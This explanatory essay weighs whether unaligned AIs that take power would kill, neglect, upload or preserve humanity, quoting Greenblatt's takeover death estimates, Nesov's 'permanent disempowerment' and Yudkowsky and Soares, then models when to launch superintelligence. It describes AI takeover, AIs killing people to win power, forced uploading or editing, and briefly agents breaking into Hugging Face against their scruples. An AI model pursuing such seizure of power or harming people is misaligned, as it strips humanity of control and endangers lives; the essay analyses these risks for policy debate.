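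One critic replied that other buyers might want something else, such as a perfect frozen copy of humanity to study. Greenblatt said he would be surprised if the highest bidder wanted to do something to people nearly as bad as killing them. Nobody has observed a trade of this kind, so it is hard to say who is right. Yet Greenblatt attributes perhaps 60 per cent of his hope to trade and 40 per cent to AIs that care a little for their own reasons.

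### Greenblatt's estimates

His figures assume that unaligned AIs have taken effectively all power, and not through honest deals with people. The figures are still relevant to Barnett's forecast, because people who lost their influence slowly and lawfully might depend just as heavily on AIs' goodwill.

Greenblatt puts the chance that AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive at about 85 per cent. He also gives a 20 per cent chance that a small motive is not enough. An AI might be so impatient that a month's delay mattered a lot to it, or be in a race with other AIs that it had to win. It might also neglect to keep people alive, as human organisations often neglect tiny, cheap tasks unrelated to their main work. Multiplying 0.85 by 0.8 gives roughly a 70 per cent chance that a small motive exists and is enough. He also gives a 30 per cent chance of a much stronger motive, which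 slightly raises the chance that AIs keep people alive.

An AI's slight concern for people protects them only from industrial growth. It would do little to stop the AI from killing people to win power, so he estimates those deaths separately.

| Cause | How many die | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large fraction die | 15% |
| AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition | 8% chance of many deaths | 4% |
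| The takeover itself, if growth does not cause extinction | About 25% of people on average | 5% |

Together these give about a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, he expects about 35 per cent of people to die on average. The expected death toll is therefore 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of everyone alive.

He calls the notes low-effort and the subject very speculative. He later became somewhat more pessimistic, and in a comment he raised his estimate of the chance that growth would kill more than half of humanity, or do something about as bad to them, from 25 to perhaps 35 per cent. He put the chance that AIs care enough for their own reasons to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people at 35 per cent. He put the chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so at 75 per cent, provided that they cared about acausal trade and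 nobody offered more for another outcome. If the two were independent and the provisos held, the chance that neither would save people would be 0.65 × 0.25, or 16 per cent. But he accepts that they are linked, because if kindness is rare among minds in general, generous buyers will be rare too. On his assumptions, the chance of having neither is therefore higher than 16 per cent.

### Permanent disempowerment

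Nesov thinks that if AI development continues on its present course, people will probably survive and live well but never again control more than a tiny part of what they could have had. He calls this *permanent disempowerment*. In a comment, he estimates about a 20 per cent chance of extinction, a 2 per cent chance that people gain a large part of the reachable universe, and perhaps a 1 per cent chance that AIs change humanity in ways it would never have wanted. That leaves about 77 per cent for permanent disempowerment.

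He expects people to live well because a superintelligence could provide knowledge and good engineering with very little effort, though matter and energy would always be limited. Once it had set aside some matter for people, it would have no reason to give them bad medicine. People mistreat farm animals while getting something useful from them, but a superintelligence would have no use for people and so no such reason to make them suffer. On this view, AIs would provide life extension almost by default. People would still be unable to grow into minds as powerful as the leading AIs, and in the extremely distant future, when energy ran short, their small allotment would limit how long they could live.

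One commenter called this a fragile balance, arguing that people would die out if AIs valued them slightly less and would share power if AIs valued them slightly more. Greenblatt's figures suggest the range is wider. An AI that cared enough to give people a billionth of its resources might keep them alive, and one that gave a thousandth, a million times as much, would still have nearly everything.

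Nesov forecasts the future of humanity, which need not include anyone now living. This is a more serious gap for anyone who hopes to benefit personally. He accepts that a very stingy superintelligence could let everyone die, keep some genetic data and the contents of the internet, and restart humanity when convenient.

### A slight preference or a slight share

A critic of Greenblatt's notes argued that someone can care slightly about a thing without spending anything on it. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1 per cent of his fruit money on apples. An AI could likewise prefer a world with people to an otherwise identical world without them and still give them nothing, because even one galaxy out of 4 billion is worth a great deal to it.

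Greenblatt answered that by slight concern he means a willingness to spend a billionth of one's resources, however large that amount is. He thinks people often care in this way, and that even fairly utilitarian people would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. This clarifies what he means, but his argument then depends on a more specific kind of concern, which is harder to count on. The critic thought this kind of concern described humans well but not AIs trained by reward.

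The critic also argued that a weak preference is less likely to survive a long plan. An AI asked to choose quickly might sometimes pick a preserved Earth over another use of the same resources, but a choice that took many steps would give it many chances to change its mind. If it had a 90 per cent chance of sticking with the plan to preserve people at each step, the chance of it doing so through all 50 steps of a plan would be about half a per cent. The agents that broke into Hugging Face similarly overrode their scruples.

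That calculation assumes that the AI is equally tempted to change its mind at every step. On Greenblatt's account, the AI makes nearly all of its sacrifice at the start, when it has to pause its expansion. Once people had a shelter or a star of their own, an AI with galaxies to use would gain almost nothing by evicting them. It would therefore be most likely to change its mind in the first years.

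Competition could make those years longer. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* assumes that the first powerful AIs are fairly nice and protect the Earth. It still predicts, without much confidence, that within 10 to 80 years most biological humans would die, die out or be uploaded with doubtful consent. It argues that the AIs that grab the most resources will leave the most descendants. If 1 per cent of AIs were greedy and their numbers grew 10 per cent faster each year than everyone else's, they would be half the population after 48 years. The other AIs could agree on a permanent safeguard, but only while they were still strong enough and still cared.

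Caring slightly about people would hardly slow an AI's growth over the long run, since an AI that gave up a billionth of its resources would grow almost exactly as fast as one that gave up nothing. A pause could matter much more in a race for the solar system, where an AI that stopped for a month might lose a planet to a rival. In such a race, people's safety would depend on whether the AIs that cared about them could agree early on what to do with the nearest planets, and enforce that agreement against the AIs that didn't care.

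### Care that goes wrong

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, another page from the supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care about people and still treat them horribly. Humans who want to preserve nature also dislike suffering, so they might remove the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI that wants to preserve people would likewise have other wishes, and it might edit people to suit those wishes.

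Even a pure desire for people to get what they want can mean many things. An AI could grant every request, including the first request to destroy humanity. It could hold people to the values of the 2020s forever. It could digitise everyone's brain and leave people unsupervised in a simulation, where the first person to master the system would become a permanent dictator. Yudkowsky and Soares use these examples to show how many ways things could go wrong, and do not predict any of them.

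Christiano replied that ordinary human kindness includes noticing when someone hates the help and trying something else. An AI would not need a complete theory of human welfare to see that people object to being killed or rewritten. Soares doubted that an AI would care in this way, though he became somewhat more open to the idea that it might keep people alive and warp them instead of killing them.

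The wish to stay alive is among the easiest human wishes to understand, and it appears throughout human writing. An AI that cared at all about what people want would probably notice it. The AI would have a much harder time learning from that writing how people should live, or what counts as the same person staying alive, because people disagree about both.

### Uploading as cheap preservation

Earth absorbs about 15 megawatts of sunlight for each person on it, while a human body needs only about 100 watts of food energy. Even if growing the food took a hundred times as much, a shelter could feed someone on about 10 kilowatts, so an AI could save a great deal of energy by keeping people alive in shelters instead of preserving Earth. It might save more by keeping people only as uploads, which would need no food, air or living space, or as stored scans, which would need hardly any power.

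Greenblatt suggests that keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, while preserving the Earth might take up to a billionth. An AI willing to give up the smaller share but not the larger one would have a strong reason to develop uploading before its industry made the planet uninhabitable. It might also want to stop people from running uploads of their own, since those could become competitors. It could close a human laboratory and continue the same research itself.

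Uploading may save less than these figures suggest. In the comments, Greenblatt says that for a patient AI the main drawback of either method is the delay at the start, while it moves people into shelters or scans them. He thinks the two delays would be similar. If so, an AI that was prepared to upload everyone could usually keep them in their bodies instead without giving up much more. It would prefer uploads only if it was very stingy or had some other reason.

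Trade could be that reason. One of his critics pointed out that an AI would have to decide what to do with people before it knew whether any buyers existed or what they wanted. Scanning people would let it decide later whether to run the minds, rebuild the bodies or sell copies to collectors.

An AI with slight concern would have less reason to work on ageing. If it cared only about the survival of the species, it could keep a few thousand people in a shelter, where they would have children and die at 85. If it wanted each living person to survive, it would have to treat ageing or scan people before they died. It might prefer scanning, since uploads wouldn't age.

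### Consent and survival

Whether a scan saves anybody depends partly on what makes someone the same person over time. One theory is that memory and character do, so an upload that remembers a woman's childhood and thinks as she did is that woman. Another is that a person is a living animal, so the upload is only a copy. A third is that survival depends on a person's point of view continuing, which nobody knows how to test. A participant in the discussion of Nesov's essay took this third position, saying that someone restored with his memories might be more like a twin brother than himself.

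Copying is a problem for the first view. If the scan left the woman's brain unharmed, she and the upload would both remember her childhood, but they could not be one person. The British philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that identity matters less than people think, and that having a successor with one's memories and character is about as good as surviving. But in a 2020 survey of philosophers by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophy, about 54 per cent leaned towards calling uploading death and 27 per cent towards calling it survival.

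Suppose the only available scan destroys the brain, and consider an 80-year-old woman with a failing heart.

| What happens | If memory and character make the person | If the living body makes the person |
|---|---|---|
| She chooses uploading, and the AI runs the upload | She survives | She dies by choice and leaves a copy |
| The AI scans her against her will and runs the upload | She survives, in a life she refused | The AI kills her and makes a copy |
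| The AI scans her, stores the file and never runs it | She never wakes up | The AI kills her and keeps a record |

If someone chooses uploading, the AI has given her something she wanted, even if she is wrong about what uploading does. But the choice has to be real. A critic of Greenblatt's notes imagined AIs steering people into a choice between dying, living plainly in a shelter, and becoming uploads with a standard of living a thousand times higher. Most people might choose to become uploads, but the critic called their consent ambiguous. Their choice would be freer if the AIs also offered good medicine in the shelter.

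The forced scan is harder to classify. If the AI developed uploading out of concern for people, the research counts as provision, because provision depends on who does the work and why. But a technology that AIs develop for people's sake can still harm those they use it on. For some people, uploading would be worse than ordinary death. One commenter mentioned religious people who expect their souls to go on and would be horrified to become exhibits in an alien zoo.

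Greenblatt counts a forced upload as death unless the person would accept it on reflection. Someone who wakes up as an upload, thinks it over and is glad would therefore not count as dead. But the AI would have to guess beforehand whether the person would come to accept it. The AI could make its guess come true by editing the person until they approved, though Greenblatt counts that as a kind of death too.

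On any of these views, a stored scan extends the woman's life only if somebody runs it. Greenblatt agrees that an upload paused forever counts as death. He expects that an AI with any motive to run the uploads would do so, because running some of them would take so few resources. But an AI that had made them only for a possible sale would have no such motive until a buyer appeared, and the buyer might be more interested in the file than in the woman. In that case, the AI would have developed uploading without providing it to anyone.

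## What the answer changes in the choice of when to build advanced AI

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI would bring life extension even when its goals differed from ours, each year of delay would deprive many of those people of centuries of life. If unaligned AIs would kill people or leave them to grow old, people would lose much less from a delay that made AI safer, and it might save nearly everyone. Barnett and jacob_cannell's disagreement about the distant future therefore affects how fast governments and companies should build AI now.

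The philosopher Nick Bostrom has analysed this choice in the most detail. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* considered it from a *person-affecting* view, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading group's notes on the book, says that the "person affecting perspective favors speed", because people now alive will probably die within a century unless new technology saves them. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes the same view to ask when people should want superintelligence, and compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal".

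### The simple bet

Bostrom first imagines a choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If a launch kills everyone with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

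(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

or when *x* is below about 97 per cent. If life after the launch were also twice as good, the limit would be 98.6 per cent.

The result depends on AI curing ageing. If a successful launch left people with only 60 years to live instead of 40, the break-even risk would fall to 33 per cent. Once ageing is cured, the length of the extended life matters much less. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called its figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but replacing it with a million would only raise the break-even risk from 97 per cent to just under 100.

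Another commenter pointed out that an average doesn't show how the years are distributed. Suppose a launch killed 97 per cent of people at once and gave the other 3 per cent 1,400 years each. The average would be 42 years, slightly better than 40, yet hardly anyone would call this an improvement. The simple bet shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, but not when the risk would be acceptable.

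Other models have produced far lower figures. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity to take, and worried that selfish actors would accept a higher one.

### When to launch

In reality, people could also wait while researchers made AI safer. Bostrom therefore lets the risk of catastrophe fall by a fixed proportion each year, while people keep dying at the usual rate. The best moment to launch comes when the risk has fallen to

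(*m*₀ − *m*₁) ÷ (*m*₀ + *r*),

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), *m*₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400), and *r* is the speed at which the risk falls. If safety work removes 10 per cent of the remaining risk each year, *r* is about 0.105 and the formula gives 19 per cent. People who started with a 50 per cent risk would wait 9.4 years to reach that point. If safety work halved the risk every year, they would wait only 3.9 years and launch at 3.4 per cent.

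Slow safety progress can also favour an early launch, because waiting then reduces the risk only slightly. In the model, if the starting risk is 50 per cent and falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best choice is to launch at once.

Bostrom then discounts future years by 3 per cent a year, assumes life is twice as good after a successful launch, and counts each extra year of life slightly less than the one before. The table shows the best delay for a starting risk of 50 per cent as he adds each change.

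| Model | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | Launch at once | 9.4 years |
| With discounting | 29.1 years | 11.3 years |
| With discounting and a better life | Launch at once | 6.7 years |
| With all three | 4.4 years | 8.4 years |

The right-hand column is fairly stable, but the left-hand one ranges from no delay to a delay of a generation. A reader who doubts that safety research is making much progress should therefore put little trust in any single answer from the model.

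In a more realistic version of the model, safety work speeds up once AGI exists, because researchers can test the actual system and use it to help them. In one scenario, AGI is five years away and the risk that it kills everyone starts at 50 per cent. The risk falls by 5 per cent a year until AGI arrives, then at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, 25 per cent a year for another year, and slowly after that. The best pause after AGI arrives is 1.3 years. If people could skip the first five years, the best choice in the model would be to skip them and still pause for 1.3 years, an approach Bostrom sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In the five-year scenario, launching after the pause still carries about a 20 per cent risk of killing everyone.

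One of his assumptions overstates the harm of waiting. He gives everyone a one-in-40 chance of dying each year, which among 8.2 billion people would mean 205 million deaths a year, more than three times the real number. An average of 40 years left to live is about right, but most of the deaths come late in that period. With the real death rate, under his formula, it would be best to wait until the risk had fallen to about 6 per cent instead of 19. That threshold would rise somewhat during a long delay, as the people now alive grew older.

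Some people would still lose by waiting. In Bostrom's model, with a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, someone who expects to live another ten years should want a delay of about four months, and someone who expects to live another 60 years should want almost 13 years. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor generally have more to gain from an early launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best delay.

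### If unaligned AIs might spare people or help them

In the models, a failed launch kills everyone. In his conclusion, Bostrom adds that the tolerable chance of a *misaligned* superintelligence is "plausibly as high as 100%", because such an AI might not kill all humans. That is true, but survivors would not necessarily live longer.

Bostrom does not work out the difference between neglect and provision, but his bet is easy to extend to cover it. This example uses 1,000 years for an extended life, a round figure that puts the break-even risk of death at 96 per cent. It assumes that the AI is certain to be unaligned and may kill people (0 years), neglect them (40 years) or provide life extension (1,000 years). The probabilities below are only illustrations.

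| Death | Neglect | Provision | Average years if people launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 0% | 20 |
| 50% | 48% | 2% | 39 |
| 0% | 100% | 0% | 40 |
| 50% | 40% | 10% | 116 |

Without a launch, people have 40 years left. Launching an AI that is certain to be unaligned therefore raises life expectancy whenever provision is more than one twenty-fourth as likely as death, however likely neglect is. If a takeover would kill half of everyone alive, as Greenblatt estimates, launching would break even at a 2.1 per cent chance of provision. On this arithmetic, Bostrom's figure of 100 per cent is defensible only if unaligned AIs have at least a small chance of treating ageing.

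Neglect looks harmless compared with never launching, because neglected people live as long as they would have anyway, but it looks much worse compared with launching later. Suppose the AI has a 50 per cent chance of being unaligned if people launch now, and a ten-year delay would halve that chance. Suppose also that an aligned AI gives everyone 1,000 years, and that people who reach the later launch still have 40 years left if AIs neglect them. The table gives average years of life per person. Its third column uses Bostrom's death rate, under which 22 per cent of people die during the delay, and its last column uses a more realistic 8 per cent.

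| What an unaligned AI would do | Launch now | Wait, Bostrom's death rate | Wait, realistic death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill everyone | 500 | 593 | 700 |
| Neglect everyone | 520 | 601 | 709 |
| Provide life extension | 1,000 | 788 | 930 |
| Each equally likely | 673 | 660 | 779 |

Waiting is almost as valuable if unaligned AIs would neglect people as if they would kill them, because in both cases people lose nearly all of the 1,000 years that an aligned AI would have given them. Someone who believes jacob_cannell's forecast, in which nobody attacks anyone, therefore has nearly as strong a reason to want this delay as someone who believes Soares.

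Launching now becomes better than waiting if unaligned AIs are likely enough to provide life extension. The probability would have to be about 30 per cent at Bostrom's death rate and about 75 per cent at the realistic rate. These thresholds assume that ten years of work would halve the chance of building an unaligned AI, and they would be much lower if the work achieved little.

The calculation also assumes that neglect is permanent. If people kept enough money and influence to build an aligned AI later, neglect would harm them less. But commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that AIs or their owners could keep people alive in misery, which would be worse than death. If 1,000 years of misery were as bad as the extended life was good, a 1 per cent chance of that misery would cancel out a 1 per cent chance of the extended life.

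### Barnett's case against delay

Barnett opposes delay partly because he thinks the risk is low and the medical gains are large. He has written that people who put the risk of extinction below about 15 per cent have good personal reasons to want AI sooner, and that delay makes sense for those who are confident the risk is high, for instance above 50 per cent.

Delaying advanced AI by a year would cause at most 62 million deaths, or about 0.76 per cent of everyone alive. Judged only by deaths among people alive today, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the chance that AI kills everyone by 0.76 percentage points. Barnett has put the risk of extinction caused directly by misaligned AI at 5 per cent, in which case the delay would have to remove about 15 per cent of that risk. If the risk were 50 per cent, removing 1.5 per cent of it would be enough. Barnett's opposition to delay therefore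 depends heavily on his low estimate of the risk, though slow progress on safety would also support it.

Barnett also disputes the moral argument that effective altruists (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) usually give for delay. They say that extinction would destroy an enormous future, so even a tiny reduction in its risk outweighs the deaths a delay would cause now. Barnett replies that this argument applies to an asteroid, which would leave nobody to replace us, but not to AI, because AIs that replaced humanity could build their own civilisation and their lives might be worth as much as ours.

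A utilitarian wants as much wellbeing as possible, whoever enjoys it, and so has no basic reason to prefer humans. Barnett concludes that the usual case for delay rests on a non-utilitarian wish to preserve the human species. He calls this wish speciesist and compares AIs replacing humans to each human generation replacing the last. He accepts that the extinction of everyone now alive would be terrible for them, but thinks their interests mostly favour building advanced AI sooner.

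Barnett accepts that a utilitarian could argue for delay on the grounds that AIs might not be conscious, or might create less wellbeing than humans would. But he says advocates of delay seldom support this argument with evidence. One critic answered that Barnett had no evidence for the opposite claim either. Barnett replied that the uncertainty applies to both claims, so people should suspend judgement.

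However, if nobody knows whether a civilisation of AIs would contain any happiness, a utilitarian has a strong reason to find out before handing the future to them, so suspending judgement does not support acceleration. A ten-year wait would lose only a tiny part of an enormous future's value, and it might prevent an irreversible mistake. Barnett's argument succeeds against people who assume that a future without humans is worthless. It is weaker against people who are unsure, and it gives no reason to hurry beyond the interests of people alive today.

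### Future generations and other things people want

Many people see nothing wrong with caring about humanity's future for its own sake. In the discussion under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, one critic compared Bostrom's person-affecting stance to that of a sociopath who would risk other people's lives to escape death. He argued that if earlier generations had taken that stance, they would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality, and we might not exist. He was also sure that almost any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile but lived happily until death, even though no living person would die sooner.

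Bostrom answered that the person-affecting view is not his complete ethics, but that working out its implications is still useful. Another participant doubted that people care much about the distant future, since they have fewer children than ever and spend little on preventing climate change. But people who care less about future generations than about themselves can still care enough to change the result.

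A commenter tested this by supposing that people would give up 10 per cent of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a 50 per cent risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's formulas imply that even this modest concern for posterity would lengthen the delay from nine years to almost 20. The risk at launch would fall from 19 to about 6 per cent.

Critics also complained that counting years of life leaves out much of what people value, such as a world they can understand or a future for their children. Some people do not want to live for centuries. Bostrom considers the view that a life, like a cup, is full after about seventy years, and agrees that it would make the best delay significantly longer. He rejects it because old age is now usually a time of illness, and so is little guide to the value of healthy years. He cites a study of hospital patients aged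 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. Those patients wanted to go on living, but their choice did not involve risking their grandchildren's lives.

Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, reads Bostrom's paper as mostly favouring a rush to build advanced AI. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls that position "abhorrent" in present circumstances. Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

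### How a delay could go wrong

A pause could also backfire. Bostrom warns that developers might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Computers and algorithms could improve during a pause, making AI progress more abrupt once the pause ended. A short pause could also become a permanent ban, and people would then lose the whole benefit of advanced AI.

He would rather a leading company use up its lead on safety work, because such a pause ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, shorter than most of the optimal pauses in his model. A longer pause would require rivals to agree. He suggests that the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed time and let inspectors check that the biggest data centres are idle.

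Opponents of a pause sometimes say that it would harm patients who died waiting for a cure. One such opponent argued that a government that stopped AI companies from developing a treatment for his cancer would have harmed him as surely as someone who held a gun to his surgeon's head. The person debating him blamed the disease and compared the government to a scientist who retires a year before making a discovery. The gun is the closer comparison in one respect, since a pause forcibly stops work that would otherwise go ahead. But unlike the surgery, a reckless launch of advanced AI would endanger everyone.

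### Surviving the wait

Fewer people would die during a delay if they had another way to survive it. Bostrom says an effective treatment for ageing, developed without full superintelligence, could make the best launch date considerably later. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, they might wait 50 years for safer AI, with a lower risk of death than ten years of waiting carries today.

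He doubts that weaker AI would reduce deaths quickly, because treatments need long trials and then have to reach billions of people. Critics replied that he never estimates how likely such a treatment is over the next few decades, although he admits how much it would matter. Barnett's hopes about mortality would require AI that people can still control to bring life extension early. If it does, the medical case for rushing to superintelligence becomes much weaker.

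Brain preservation is another possibility. Technicians would use chemicals and cold to fix the structure of a dying person's brain, then store it until someone could repair the body or upload the mind. This depends on memories being stored in lasting physical structure, and most of the neuroscientists surveyed in 2025 accepted that they are. Doctors in a related survey typically gave a 25 per cent chance that a preserved patient could ever be revived.

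The survey answers are opinions, and nobody has revived a preserved human brain or read a memory from one. Researchers trying to decode a memory from a preserved brain expect to succeed within about five years. Success would support the central premise but would still be far short of reviving a person. The surveys also asked about good preservation, but many people die suddenly or far from anyone who could preserve them in time.

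Advocates of brain preservation argue that anyone who expects superintelligence to cure ageing should also expect it to rescue a well-preserved brain. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* therefore found it absurd to launch immediately at a 50 per cent risk, as some of Bostrom's results recommend. Someone who appears to be Bostrom replied, agreeing that better preservation would justify a longer wait. He added that present methods may have been good enough for decades, but that hardly anyone has used them and the social obstacles "seem formidable".

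The share of people who choose preservation matters as much as the chance that it works. Suppose a ten-year delay leads to eight deaths in every hundred people. If all eight chose preservation and each had a 25 per cent chance of revival, the expected loss would fall from eight lives to six. If only one in ten of them chose it, the expected loss would fall only to 7.8.

Preservation would also help only if someone later wanted to revive the people in storage. An aligned AI presumably would. In an economy of indifferent AIs, preserved people would be even easier to neglect than the living, because they could not work, vote or argue for themselves, and others would control any money they had left for their revival.
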